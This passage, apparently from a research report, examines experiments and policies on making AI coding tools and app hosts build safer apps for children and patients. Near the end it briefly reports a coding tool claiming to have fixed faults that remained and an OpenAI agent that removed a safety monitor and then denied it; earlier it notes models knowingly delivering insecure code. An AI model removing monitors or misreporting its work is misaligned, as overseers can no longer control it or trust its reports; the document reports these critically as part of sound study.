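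The American rule may even discourage a service from finding out what it hosts. The rule covers a service that has "actual knowledge" that it is collecting personal information directly from users of someone else's children's app. Lovable would presumably argue that it only stores the data for the builder, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer that the company not know which of its customers' apps are for children.

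Requiring approval before publication is easiest to justify where a mistake can injure someone quickly and an expert can say what the right answer is, as with a dosage calculator. For reading games and school quizzes, the burden would probably outweigh the benefit. Liability is a weak substitute for approval of those apps, because it depends on builders fearing legal claims that are very rare. Legal duties would be better based on whether an app stores information about other people's children than on its price. Parents, teachers and sole traders would then have the same duty to test who can read that information, unless their app stores none.

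## Experiments on making coding models build safer apps

A duty to test who can read pupils' records would matter less if the coding model wrote the right database rule in the first place. Researchers have tried to make models do so by changing the request, the harness, the model or its training. In the most direct attempt, Deng and colleagues took 70 of the flaws they had found in their audit of 200 apps, restored each project to the point just before the flaw appeared, and had a coding model build the same feature again.

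### Seventy old flaws and eight conditions

The researchers drew the flaws at random from those where they could recover the earlier code, reconstruct the task and judge the outcome clearly. The sample covered every kind of failure from the audit except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. In each new request, they asked for the original feature without hinting at the flaw, then checked whether the same flaw or a similar one had come back.

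In the baseline condition, OpenAI's mid-range model GPT-5.6 Terra worked in a default harness from a short request like one a non-expert might type. Each of the other seven conditions changed one thing. With three repeats, there were 70 × 8 × 3 = 1,680 runs, and the flaw reappeared in 434 of them.

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw returned (of 210) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asks for production-ready code | 23 | 11.0% |
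| Harness with security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| Prompt asks for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| Prompt asks the model to check its own changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Baseline | 54 | 25.7% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical prompt | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for code that was "ready for production" and using the hardened harness each more than halved the rate. Asking the model to "review your changes" barely changed it, perhaps because that request gives the model no standard to review against.

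The detailed technical prompt did worst. Deng and colleagues concluded from the records of the runs that the model followed the specification more literally and used less of its own judgement about security. A teacher who has a chatbot turn her request into a detailed technical specification might therefore end up with a less secure app, though the experiment didn't test specifications written by chatbots.

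The production-ready prompt helped most with unstated security rules, such as the reading app's missing database rule, where the flaw rate fell from 24.2% to 6.1%. These flaws made up 31% of the replayed sample but 55.5% of the flaws in the audit. Weighting the results to match the audit gives rates of about 25% for the baseline, 9% for the production-ready prompt and 11% for the hardened harness, so the sample's different mix of flaws doesn't explain the improvement. Forgotten to-dos came back in six of 21 runs both with and without the harness.

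The researchers chose cases in which an agent had already failed, and an agent's results vary from run to run, so some flaws would probably have disappeared if the original model had tried again. The baseline rate therefore doesn't show that Terra has stopped making three-quarters of the old mistakes. The experiment also counted only the return of the original flaw, so a run that avoided it could still have introduced a different one or built a feature that didn't work.

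### How certain the differences are

If all 210 baseline runs were independent, the 95% margin of error would be

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.257 \times 0.743}{210}} \approx 0.059,$$

or about six points either way. But the runs include three attempts at each of 70 flaws, and attempts at the same flaw tend to end alike. The three repeats disagreed in 123 of the 560 combinations of flaw and condition (22%). Had the repeats been unrelated, more than half would have disagreed.

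That pattern implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between repeats, which widens the margin of error by a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 2 \times 0.6} \approx 1.5$, to about nine points. The true baseline rate for flaws like these could therefore be from about 17% to 35%.

By the same calculation, the difference between the baseline and either of the two best conditions has a margin of error of about 11 points. The observed differences are 14.8 and 13.8 points, so both improvements are probably real. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than this margin implies, because every condition used the same 70 flaws. The two best conditions differ by only two runs, which is too few to rank them.

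The stronger model's result is effectively the same as the baseline, since the flaw came back in just one more run. The small improvements from asking for well-structured code or a self-check could also be due to chance. The increase with the detailed prompt is too large to be due to chance, while the increase with the weaker model is only just too large.

### Ten risky steps in one app

As with the benchmark error rates, small risks add up over a whole app. Suppose that a builder's app involves ten such steps, and that the model gets each one wrong independently at the rate from the experiment. With the production-ready prompt, the chance of at least one flaw is

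$$1 - (1 - 0.11)^{10} \approx 0.69,$$

and at the baseline rate it is about 95%. Even the best condition would leave most such apps with a flaw.

This is only an illustration, because the replayed steps were past failures, which are probably harder than ordinary steps, and because mistakes tend to cluster. At the extreme, if every app had either ten flaws or none, the chance of a flawed app would stay at 11%. The real figure for ten equally difficult steps is probably between 11% and 69%.

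### Risks the model recognised but didn't fix

The researchers also read the records of the 434 runs in which the flaw returned. In 90 of them (20.7%), the model explicitly acknowledged the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway. It often added a warning, a code comment or a recommendation instead of a fix.

For the reading app, such a warning might come at the end of a long summary and advise the teacher to review the row-level security policies before going live. A programmer would know how to do that, but the teacher might not read that far, and if she did, she would have to ask the model what it meant. The model could have written the policies itself, because it would already have had everything it needed to do so.

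The records of the other 344 runs contain no such acknowledgement. The model may have missed the problem, or noticed it without saying so. A better response to recognised risks would therefore have prevented at most about a fifth of these failures, unless it also led the model to look for more risks. Deng and colleagues don't report how often the model recognised a risk and fixed it, so the 20.7% doesn't measure the share of recognised risks that go unfixed.

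An earlier experiment supports the same conclusion. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 pick out likely weaknesses from a standard catalogue before it wrote code for each of the 186 tasks in the current version of the SusVibes benchmark. When the code worked but was insecure, the model had listed 56% of the weaknesses that the tasks were designed to test. This is weaker evidence that the model recognized the weaknesses, because it listed about seven per task and most tasks tested only one.

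Listing the risks beforehand made the code slightly more secure but less likely to work. The number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose from 22 to 27, while the number that worked at all fell from 106 to 93. When the researchers named the right weakness themselves, 28 solutions were secure and 103 worked. They suspect that the model sometimes focused so much on security that it neglected the feature. A builder would immediately notice the 13 lost features, but not the five extra secure solutions, and might well ask for a simpler version.

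### A paragraph of security requirements

Deng and colleagues' best prompt didn't mention security. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, Andročec (2026) tested a full paragraph of security requirements, such as hashing passwords, protecting cookies, and letting users act only on their own records. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each built 100 web apps twice, once with the paragraph and once without it. Automatic scanners then examined all 400 builds.

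The paragraph reduced the number of findings per app by 35%, with a similar effect in both tools. Serious findings in the apps' own code fell from 103 to 54. Three of the 200 apps with the paragraph failed to start, compared with five of those without it, though this is a very basic test of whether an app works.

The same paragraph made the apps bigger, roughly doubling the number of outside software packages that each app declared, from about three to over six. Serious security warnings about such packages rose from 198 to 344, because the scanners had more packages to check and a few popular choices brought in components with known flaws. Among the apps whose descriptions mentioned no users or accounts, 36 of 38 included a package for logins or sessions with the paragraph, compared with 17 of 38 without it. An unneeded login could lead a children's game to collect personal data that it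 otherwise wouldn't.

The choice of package seems to matter a lot. Twelve apps met the requirements without using any package that contained the troublesome components, and they had no serious package warnings. The 67 apps that used at least one such package had about five serious warnings each. Andročec suggests naming suitable packages in the prompt, but hasn't yet tested that in a controlled comparison.

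Most of the improvement came from protective settings such as page headers and cookie options, which a scanner can easily detect. A scanner has no information about which pupils each teacher should be able to see, so the 35% is weak evidence about the flaw in the reading app. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) describes a much smaller pilot that tested for flaws of that type by hand. It compared two versions of each of six apps, one built with a section of security requirements and one without. Confirmed findings fell from 51 to 24 with the section, and all 13 critical or high-severity findings were in the versions without it. Both versions of each app passed basic checks of their main functions. Andročec alone decided which findings were real, so a repeat with independent reviewers would be useful.

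In both trials the tools built each app in a single pass, but most builders keep asking for changes. The pilot paper cites a 2025 experiment by Shukla, Joshi and Syed in which five rounds of AI refinement increased critical vulnerabilities by 37.6%. Nobody has shown how long the benefit of an opening paragraph lasts once the teacher asks for changes, such as a new badge or a second class.

### Why some prompts help more than others

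The evidence on security prompts is mixed. Wu and colleagues used a one-sentence security prompt to nearly double how often one model wrote code that both worked and was secure. Jha and colleagues cite research in which such prompts changed the kinds of weaknesses in the code but did not reliably reduce the total number.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) got some of the largest gains in *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*. In their method, one AI model reads the task and names the weaknesses that could arise, and the model that writes the code then gets standard advice on those weaknesses. They tried it on short programming tasks with six commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt didn't mention security, 21.8% of the programs were safe. A plain request for secure code raised that to 84.3%, and the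 advice on particular weaknesses raised it to 95.4%.

Those tasks exaggerate the problem and probably the improvement too. Some explicitly call for an unsafe technique, so a model that follows instructions fails unless it is also told to put safety first. A small AI model trained for the purpose graded the results, and nobody tested the programs by attacking them. The more useful finding is that relevant advice worked better than random advice. On a group of openly available models, advice about the right weaknesses made 91.2% of programs safe, compared with 44.2% for advice about random ones, so extra security text alone doesn't account for the gain.

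The effect may be smaller in Zhao and colleagues' experiment because their agent had to add features to large existing projects. Andročec argues that a security prompt helps most when a model is choosing the defaults for a new app, which would benefit builders who start from scratch. But the production-ready prompt still helped in Deng and colleagues' experiment, where the model was also adding to existing projects. Part of the difference may therefore come from the age of Zhao and colleagues' model, Claude Sonnet 4, which is several generations old.

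### AI reviewers and false alarms

*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) points out that a builder who can't read code is likely to have an AI model review it. While choosing a grader, Xu and colleagues measured how well this works by giving several models 400 flawed and 400 safe pieces of code.

| Reviewer | Flawed pieces flagged | Safe pieces flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91% | 76% |
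| Claude Sonnet | 90% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88% | 62% |
| CodeQL, a conventional scanner | 38% | 37% |
| Small model trained for this task | 97% | 6% |

The general-purpose models missed few flaws but raised alarms about most of the safe code. Suppose that a quarter of the pieces in an app are flawed, close to the baseline rate in the replay experiment. If GPT-5.5 flags a piece, the chance that it is really flawed is

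$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.91}{0.25 \times 0.91 + 0.75 \times 0.76} \approx 0.29.$$

The warning raises the builder's estimate of the chance of a flaw only from 25% to 29%. A piece with no warning has about an 11% chance of a flaw, but only one piece in five would get no warning. Some of the "safe" samples may have had other flaws that the reviewers were right to flag, in which case the models did better than this. The last row shows that false alarms aren't inevitable, but that model's training prepared it for this kind of test, and it might do much worse on a whole app.

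More reviewers don't necessarily help. In one case described in *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), more than 80 AI agents, including some assigned to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a vulnerability in the encryption software OpenSSL that didn't exist. The paper favours practical tests over more debate between agents. In the reading app, sending the database a request as a stranger would show whether a reported vulnerability is real.

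*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI agents can replace human reviewers, but accepts that a model from the same family as the one that wrote the code may miss the mistakes that family tends to make. It recommends using several independent reviewers, possibly based on different models.

When Xu and colleagues had the openly available models find and repair faults in their own drafts, 54.9% of the programs were safe. The figure was 33.9% with a plain request for secure code and 91.2% when the researchers named the likely weaknesses beforehand. So self-review can help, but on these tasks it was much less effective than knowing what to guard against before starting.

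### Training and generated tests

A model trained to build safer apps by default would help the teacher even if she never mentioned security. *SecureVibe* compares ways of training Qwen 3.5 35B to do this. Qwen is an openly available model, much weaker than the ones behind the main app-building services.

The obvious method is to show the model many examples of secure code. When the model wrote a whole back end, this raised the share of solutions that both worked and were secure from 18.5% to 27.9%. When the model had to add features to existing projects, that share fell from 13.3% to 9.3%, even though slightly more of the code worked. The researchers think the model learned to imitate the features without learning to look for risks.

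They then added exercises on identifying unstated security requirements and writing security tests. After these, each version of the model practised either by trial and error against real tests or with hints about the likely weakness. With trial and error, the share of secure back ends rose to 33.9%. With hints, the share of secure additions to existing projects reached 15.3%, only two points above the untrained model. The gains in function and security carried over to SusVibes and *BaxBench*, which the researchers had kept out of training.

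Training therefore avoided the loss of function that Zhao and colleagues saw with prompts, and the model also got slightly better at ordinary programming tasks. But most of its solutions were still insecure or didn't work.

| Trial | What changed | Working code | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Model lists likely risks first | 57.0% → 50.0% | 11.8% → 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Researchers name the risk | 57.0% → 55.4% | 11.8% → 15.1% |
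| Xu and colleagues, in at least one of ten attempts | Prompt asks for secure code | 81.1% → 80.8% | 49.7% → 61.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, in at least one of ten attempts | Second model names likely risks | 81.1% → 78.9% | 49.7% → 69.6% |
| *SecureVibe*, existing projects | Training with hints | 58.3% → 60.0% | 13.3% → 15.3% |
| *SecureVibe*, whole back ends | Training by trial and error | 33.7% → 51.0% | 18.5% → 33.9% |

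The project also offers some evidence on tests that a model writes for its own code. The researchers compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the untrained Qwen model on tasks where both had produced working code. Sol's security advantage correlated with adding the relevant protection ($r = 0.65$) and planning for the risk ($r = 0.50$), but only weakly with testing for it ($r = 0.19$). These correlations don't show what would happen if a model were made to write more tests. A weak link would make sense, though, because a model that doesn't account for a stranger's request won't write a test for one.

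### No trial with children or patients

No published trial appears to have tested whether a coding model builds a safer app when told that the users are children or patients. Among the closest work, *Reasoning over Boundaries* (2025) tests models on writing stories for children and on writing secure code, but in separate scenarios. *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children* (2026) proposes a way to design such apps, and *Children Are Not the Enemy* (2026) leaves test suites and other tools for developers of children's software to future work.

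The gap matters for patients too. One live app in Deng and colleagues' study, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large amount of customer information.

The trials of security prompts also leave out subject-matter correctness.

The effect of a sentence such as "the users are seven-year-olds" is hard to predict. The model might store less data, leave out the public leaderboard and accept 2/4 as an answer, or it might change only the colours and the size of the buttons. It could also add an age check that asks for a date of birth, much as the paragraph of security requirements led to login packages in apps without users.

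Andročec's design, in which each app is built twice from descriptions that differ by one sentence, would suit such a trial. Generating all 400 apps in that experiment took less than 28 hours of computing time. Assessing the apps would be harder, because scanners can't judge whether a phonics lesson or a dose is correct. Teachers and clinicians would have to try the apps without knowing which version they had, and someone with security training would have to try to retrieve pupils' records without authorization.

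## What model developers and hosts could reasonably do

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have rules about children and AI, but these mostly concern apps in which a child talks to a model. The teacher's published reading app has no model running inside it, so most of them don't cover it. The rules on medical advice have a similar gap.

### Rules that depend on a model running in the app

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* covers people who use its models through another company's product, so it applies to a teacher who builds with Claude on Lovable, even if she has never read it. Its strictest requirements concern recommendations that can seriously affect someone's health, money, legal rights or education. If a builder uses Claude to recommend a dose, a qualified person must review it and be free to change it before the patient receives it. The builder must also tell the patient that AI produced the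 recommendation.

These requirements probably don't apply to a dosage calculator that Claude wrote but plays no part in running. The policy exempts the use of "a fixed rule, formula, or algorithm" where the model makes no judgement about the individual. That exemption makes sense when a hospital has Claude apply a formula its pharmacists have approved. But the fixed formula in Ahmed's fluid calculator was wrong.

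General educational content is exempt too. The education rules cover matters such as admissions, grading that decides who graduates, and findings of misconduct, so a fractions game doesn't need a qualified reviewer.

| App made with Claude | What Anthropic's policies specifically require |
|---|---|
| A tutor in which pupils chat with Claude | Safeguards for minors, and telling users that they are talking to AI |
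| An app in which Claude suggests a patient's dose | Review by a qualified person, and telling the patient about the AI |
| A dosage calculator with a fixed formula that Claude wrote | Probably nothing |
| The reading app | Probably nothing |

Anthropic may also supply standing instructions on child safety for products in which minors talk to Claude, though it warns that such measures aren't infallible. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* deals mostly with sexual exploitation. It says developers are best placed to handle the risks of their own products because they control the design and know the users.

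OpenAI takes much the same view of developers. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) announced ready-made filtering rules for six kinds of content, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and harmful body ideals. These rules could help if the teacher added a chat box, although OpenAI wrote them for teenagers, not seven-year-olds. They don't cover how the app handles its table of pupils or teaches the sound of the letter c. OpenAI also has principles for how its models should treat users under 18, but the children using the reading app never talk to one of its models.

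Google's terms are the strictest of the three, since they might forbid the reading app altogether, however well the teacher had built it.

### The Model Spec and people outside the conversation

OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, comes closer to covering the code itself. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, says that models should use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. The missing database rule is such a situation, because the teacher never mentioned who should be able to read her table.

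Under OpenAI's revised Model Spec, models should account for the foreseeable consequences of their actions, consider the circumstances of the people affected, and follow relevant professional norms, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). A competent programmer would restrict access to children's records without being told to, so a model that followed the Spec should do the same.

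The harder case is a builder who knowingly asks for something that puts other people at risk. Suppose the teacher wants a public leaderboard with every pupil's full name and reading level. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage under which the model may raise "overlooked consequences" but should not substitute its own judgement for the user's. The model could therefore point out that strangers will see who the slowest readers are, and offer nicknames instead.

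If the teacher insists, the Spec gives less guidance. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) describes most of the Spec's rules as defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Users can now also override the rule about controlling side effects. But Mowshowitz notes that the firmest rules now put more emphasis on the exposure of private information. An override makes sense when the user bears the risk herself, but the teacher would also be risking the data of pupils who haven't agreed to that risk.

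Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. He also contrasts the Spec's rules with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasises character and virtue. A model trained on that approach would presumably act as a conscientious programmer would for a client who can't read code. It would add the missing rule too, but its answer on the leaderboard would be harder to predict.

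Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, and in the replay experiment its models sometimes identified a risk but still delivered the insecure code.

### New tables that start closed

Supabase, the database provider behind many of these apps, has changed the default access settings for new tables. Previously, every new table was immediately reachable through the database's public address, and only row-level security could keep strangers away from the records. Supabase (2026) explains that this was convenient when a person reviewed each change to a database. Now AI agents also create tables, and often nobody reviews their work.

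Under the new default, a table stays closed until someone explicitly grants access to it. Supabase applied this to new projects from 30 May 2026 and extended it to new tables in existing projects on 30 October. Once someone has granted access, row-level security works as before.

| State of the reading app's table | Teacher's page | Stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Old default, no row-level security | Works | Gets every pupil |
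| New default, no access granted | Shows an error | Gets nothing |
| Access granted to signed-in accounts, no row-level security | Works | Gets every pupil after signing up |
| Access granted, with the correct rule | Works | Gets nothing |

The improvement is in the second row. A forgotten step used to be invisible, but now it breaks the teacher's page, so she will notice and ask for a fix.

But the repair may go wrong. The error message includes the command that would grant the missing access, so that an agent can fix the problem itself. Supabase tells developers to add row-level security and its rules in the same step, but an agent can clear the error by running only the suggested command. The app then moves from the second row to the third, and the teacher sees her 28 pupils and assumes that nothing is wrong. Some of the flaws in the 200-app audit arose in a similar way.

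Supabase also offers a setting that turns on row-level security for new tables. If it is on and no one has written an access rule, the database returns no records, so a forgotten rule would leave the teacher with an empty class list instead of an open database. App-building services could use both settings in every database they create. More first drafts would fail, and the coding model would have to repair them properly.

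Existing tables keep the access they had, as Abbi Labs' *Is your Lovable, Bolt or Cursor app leaking keys or data?* points out to potential customers. If the teacher built her app in September on the old default, the October change does not protect her pupils.

### Sharing settings, scans and suspension

Researchers told Axios that some app-building services also made whole apps public unless the builder changed a setting. Amjad Masad of Replit replied that builders can change their privacy settings at any time with a single click. This option helps only builders who know what the setting does.

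VPNCentral reports that Lovable admitted many users had probably taken "public" to mean only that people could see the finished app. Public projects had also exposed their code and the builder's chats with the AI. Lovable had once blocked access to those chats, but accidentally restored it when it changed its permissions in February 2026. A builder who had checked her settings in January would have had no reason to check them again. The company has since made the chats private again.

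According to *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026), no report up to 12 November showed a general change to Grok Build's default of sharing an app with anyone who has the link. The developer of Muse, another AI product, responded faster to a similar problem. In October a researcher showed that strangers could find some of Muse's shared links through records of address lookups, and the developer switched off sharing immediately.

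Those records contain only the domain name at the start of an address, so a less drastic remedy would be for the host to put the hard-to-guess part of the link after the domain name. People could still forward the link, so this wouldn't be enough for pupils' records.

Dharampal-Hornby and Pratty report that Lovable offers penetration tests through the security firm Aikido, in addition to its optional scan before publication. In November 2026, after the Crissy Field scan, Lovable's security chief proposed suspending apps whose builders leave flaws unfixed.

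Nobody appears to have published a before-and-after measurement of any of these changes. The Crissy Field results suggest that an optional scan isn't enough. Lovable offered one in February, yet Crissy Field found e-mail addresses in the data from thousands of projects archived by September. Some of those addresses were meant to be public, and nobody knows how many leaks the scan prevented.

Supabase's change would be easier to evaluate because researchers could send the same requests to databases created shortly before and after the new default took effect, then compare how many return personal data.

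### Building the reading app again

Suppose the teacher starts over, with a coding model and a service that take more care. She types the same request.

The teacher's request mentions children and a page that shows how each is doing, so it's clear that the app will hold information about other people's children. The model still has to ask whether anyone outside her class will use the app. One question takes her a few seconds to answer, but she might click through a dozen without reading them, so the model should ask only when the answer would change what it builds. Asking won't reveal that a colleague will forward the link next month, because the teacher doesn't know that yet.

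The model can then reduce what the app stores. The progress page has to tell pupils apart, but it doesn't need their names. The app could assign each child a nickname made from one of 12 colours and one of 12 animals, which gives 144 combinations, enough for five classes of 28. The teacher would keep a paper list of who is who. An assigned nickname is safer than an empty box labelled "nickname", because many people would type a real name into it. However, the teacher has to look up "Blue Fox" whenever she wants to know whose score it is, and she may lose the list. The model also can't detect whether she later asks for names in another column because the nicknames annoy her.

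Next, the model sets the database rule without being asked and tests it. It can create two test teacher accounts, each with one made-up pupil, and request every row in the table, once without signing in and once as the first teacher.

| Rule on the table | Rows returned when signed out | Rows returned to the first teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 |
| Missing | 2 | 2 |
| Any signed-in account may read | 0 | 2 |
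| Too strict | 0 | 0 |

Each rule gives a different pair of numbers, although the first three looked identical on the teacher's own page. A similar test could try to change the score of one of the other teacher's pupils. The procedure takes seconds, but it assumes that each teacher should see only her own class. A school where two teachers share a class would need a different rule.

A builder could run this test herself, and Anthropic allows its models to test systems that the user owns. But Base44's terms might forbid the test, and most builders wouldn't know how to run it. A service that ran the test automatically would solve both problems.

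The phonics needs a different kind of check. The model could ask which reading scheme the school follows, compare each word and sound with it, and produce a page where the teacher can play every recording. At five seconds each, 120 recordings would take her ten minutes. She would hear the voice say "see" for the c in "cat", which a comparison of written lists would miss. For the fractions game, the model could multiply the fractions out and test answers such as 2/4 and 0/0. But if the model misreads a trusted source, a test based on the same misreading will still pass. These checks also don't show whether children learn to read with the app.

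When the app is ready, the teacher should get a note of two or three sentences about what nobody has checked. She might learn from it that a stranger couldn't read the scores, but that no one had listened to the recordings. Such a note takes almost no effort to produce, but it can't find a fault by itself.

The model's account of its work can also be false. Google's tool reported to the Romanian teacher that it had fixed faults that were still there. Constantin mentions a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent removed a safety monitor and, according to the company, later denied it. The service should therefore write the note from the recorded test results, without relying on the model's account.

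The model could also suggest who should review the app. This teacher may be qualified to judge the ordinary phonics herself, but if she adds exercises for dyslexic pupils, she should probably ask a specialist. For a dosage calculator, the model could give a clinician the formula, the guideline it came from and a few worked examples, which would make the review much quicker. Someone working alone in a small clinic may still struggle to find even one of the two outside reviewers Ahmed recommends. A clinician's approval also wouldn't cover the database or any later version of the app.

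Finally, the service could withhold the public link if the stranger's request had returned any pupils' records. The teacher could keep editing and privately testing the app while the model fixed the rule, which would probably take a few minutes. A warning from an AI reviewer shouldn't be enough to block publication, because general-purpose models flagged most of the safe code in Xu and colleagues' test. The block also wouldn't catch a wrong sound, so it would let through an app that was secure but misleading.

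### What only the host can do after publication

The coding model stops working on the app when the teacher closes the page. If someone finds a new vulnerability in November, or a second school joins, the model can't respond until she returns. The host keeps running the app and can retest it on a schedule.

Automatic tests are cheap even at Lovable's scale. Abbi Labs advertises a check from outside that takes about 30 seconds. For the rough estimate of 135,000 new public Lovable apps a week, that would come to

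$$\frac{135{,}000 \times 30}{3600} = 1{,}125 \text{ hours},$$

or about seven computers running around the clock. The half-hour human inspection considered earlier would take about 1,700 people. Repeating the automatic test after every update would cost more, but it would solve the problem of approvals that expire when the teacher asks for a new badge.

The host can also act when a builder doesn't. Suspending an app protects the data immediately but takes the app away from people who rely on it. Suspending a reading game means children miss an evening's homework, while suspending a clinic's appointment list without notice could do more harm than the leak. A host could start by closing strangers' access to the exposed table and telling the builder, and suspend the whole app only if that didn't work. It would have less reason to delay suspension if it saw signs that someone was already copying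 records.

Telling people about exposed apps seems to help sometimes. Axios found that some exposed apps had gone offline within days after the companies heard about them. A message from the host inside the builder's account should be easier to trust than an e-mail from an unknown security firm.

Hosts have limits too. Lovable's customers can export their code and run it elsewhere, and the new host may check nothing. If the builder kept using the same database provider, such as Supabase, that provider could still test the database. Suspending an app doesn't undo a leak, and a host can't tell from the app's traffic whether children are learning the right sounds.

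### Four positions on who should act

The case for setting safe defaults without asking is strongest where the right choice hardly depends on the user. Models can't detect who uses an app, but a rule that limits each teacher to her own pupils is a sensible starting point whether those pupils are seven or 17. There is no safe default for a dose or a phonics lesson, because the right choice depends on the user. Where safe defaults are possible, they help builders who have never heard of row-level security and wouldn't know to ask for it. They can also have side effects, such as the login packages that appeared in apps without users in Andročec's experiment.

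Questions and warnings can prompt users to supply information the model lacks, but people ignore warnings, especially ones they don't understand. Dor Zvi of Red Access told Axios, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security". He said his mother builds apps with Lovable and is unlikely to think about who has access to what.

The service could, however, warn the teacher without teaching her security. Instead of advising her to review her access policies, it could open a panel headed "What anyone on the internet can read" that lists the names of her 28 pupils. She can judge whether those names should be public. The panel would be easy to test with non-programmers, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

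Blocking publication works even on builders who skip every warning, but a crude block would also stop useful tools. In the Crissy Field scan, which Cornelißen summarises, 17,261 of the projects that sent database entries to strangers showed no e-mail addresses, and many of those were probably harmless. A service could let the builder mark a table as intentionally public, and ask for a separate confirmation if the table seemed to contain names or dates of birth.

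Some builders would confirm anything to get their link, and a few would move their code to another host. But careless builders are a much bigger part of the problem than determined ones, since only 0.8% of the flaws in the 200-app audit came from requests for something unsafe.

For dosage calculators, a service could require a named clinician to approve the formula before it issues a public link. This would keep some good tools offline, including ones made by clinicians with no colleague to ask. But a wrong dose can injure someone before anybody notices the mistake, so the requirement seems justified for these calculators, though it wouldn't be for a fractions game.

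Blocks also make false assurance more likely, because an app that has passed looks approved. Abbi Labs runs 23 technical checks for problems such as leaked keys, exposed files and tables that anyone can read. The fractions game could pass every one and still reject 2/4. Like most of the security firms' scans, the checks could also miss the faulty rule that admits any signed-in account. A service can reduce the risk of misreading by reporting exactly what it tested, such as "A visitor without an account could not read the scores on 5 December", instead of showing a green badge labelled "Secure".

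The remaining position is to leave responsibility with the builder. Lovable's objection to the 2025 vulnerability record, which Intruder reproduces, relies on this position. A good argument for it is that builders know things about their users that no company does, and that people who make an app only for themselves shouldn't need anyone's permission. Leaving responsibility with builders also keeps services from banning whole categories of apps to protect themselves.

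But a builder can only take responsibility for what she can find out. The teacher can decide whether a classroom assistant should see the scores, and she can listen to the recordings, so it is reasonable to leave those jobs with her. She can't easily find out what her database sends to a stranger, but the host can check in seconds with much the same request for every app. It is reasonable to expect the host to run that check and show her the result.
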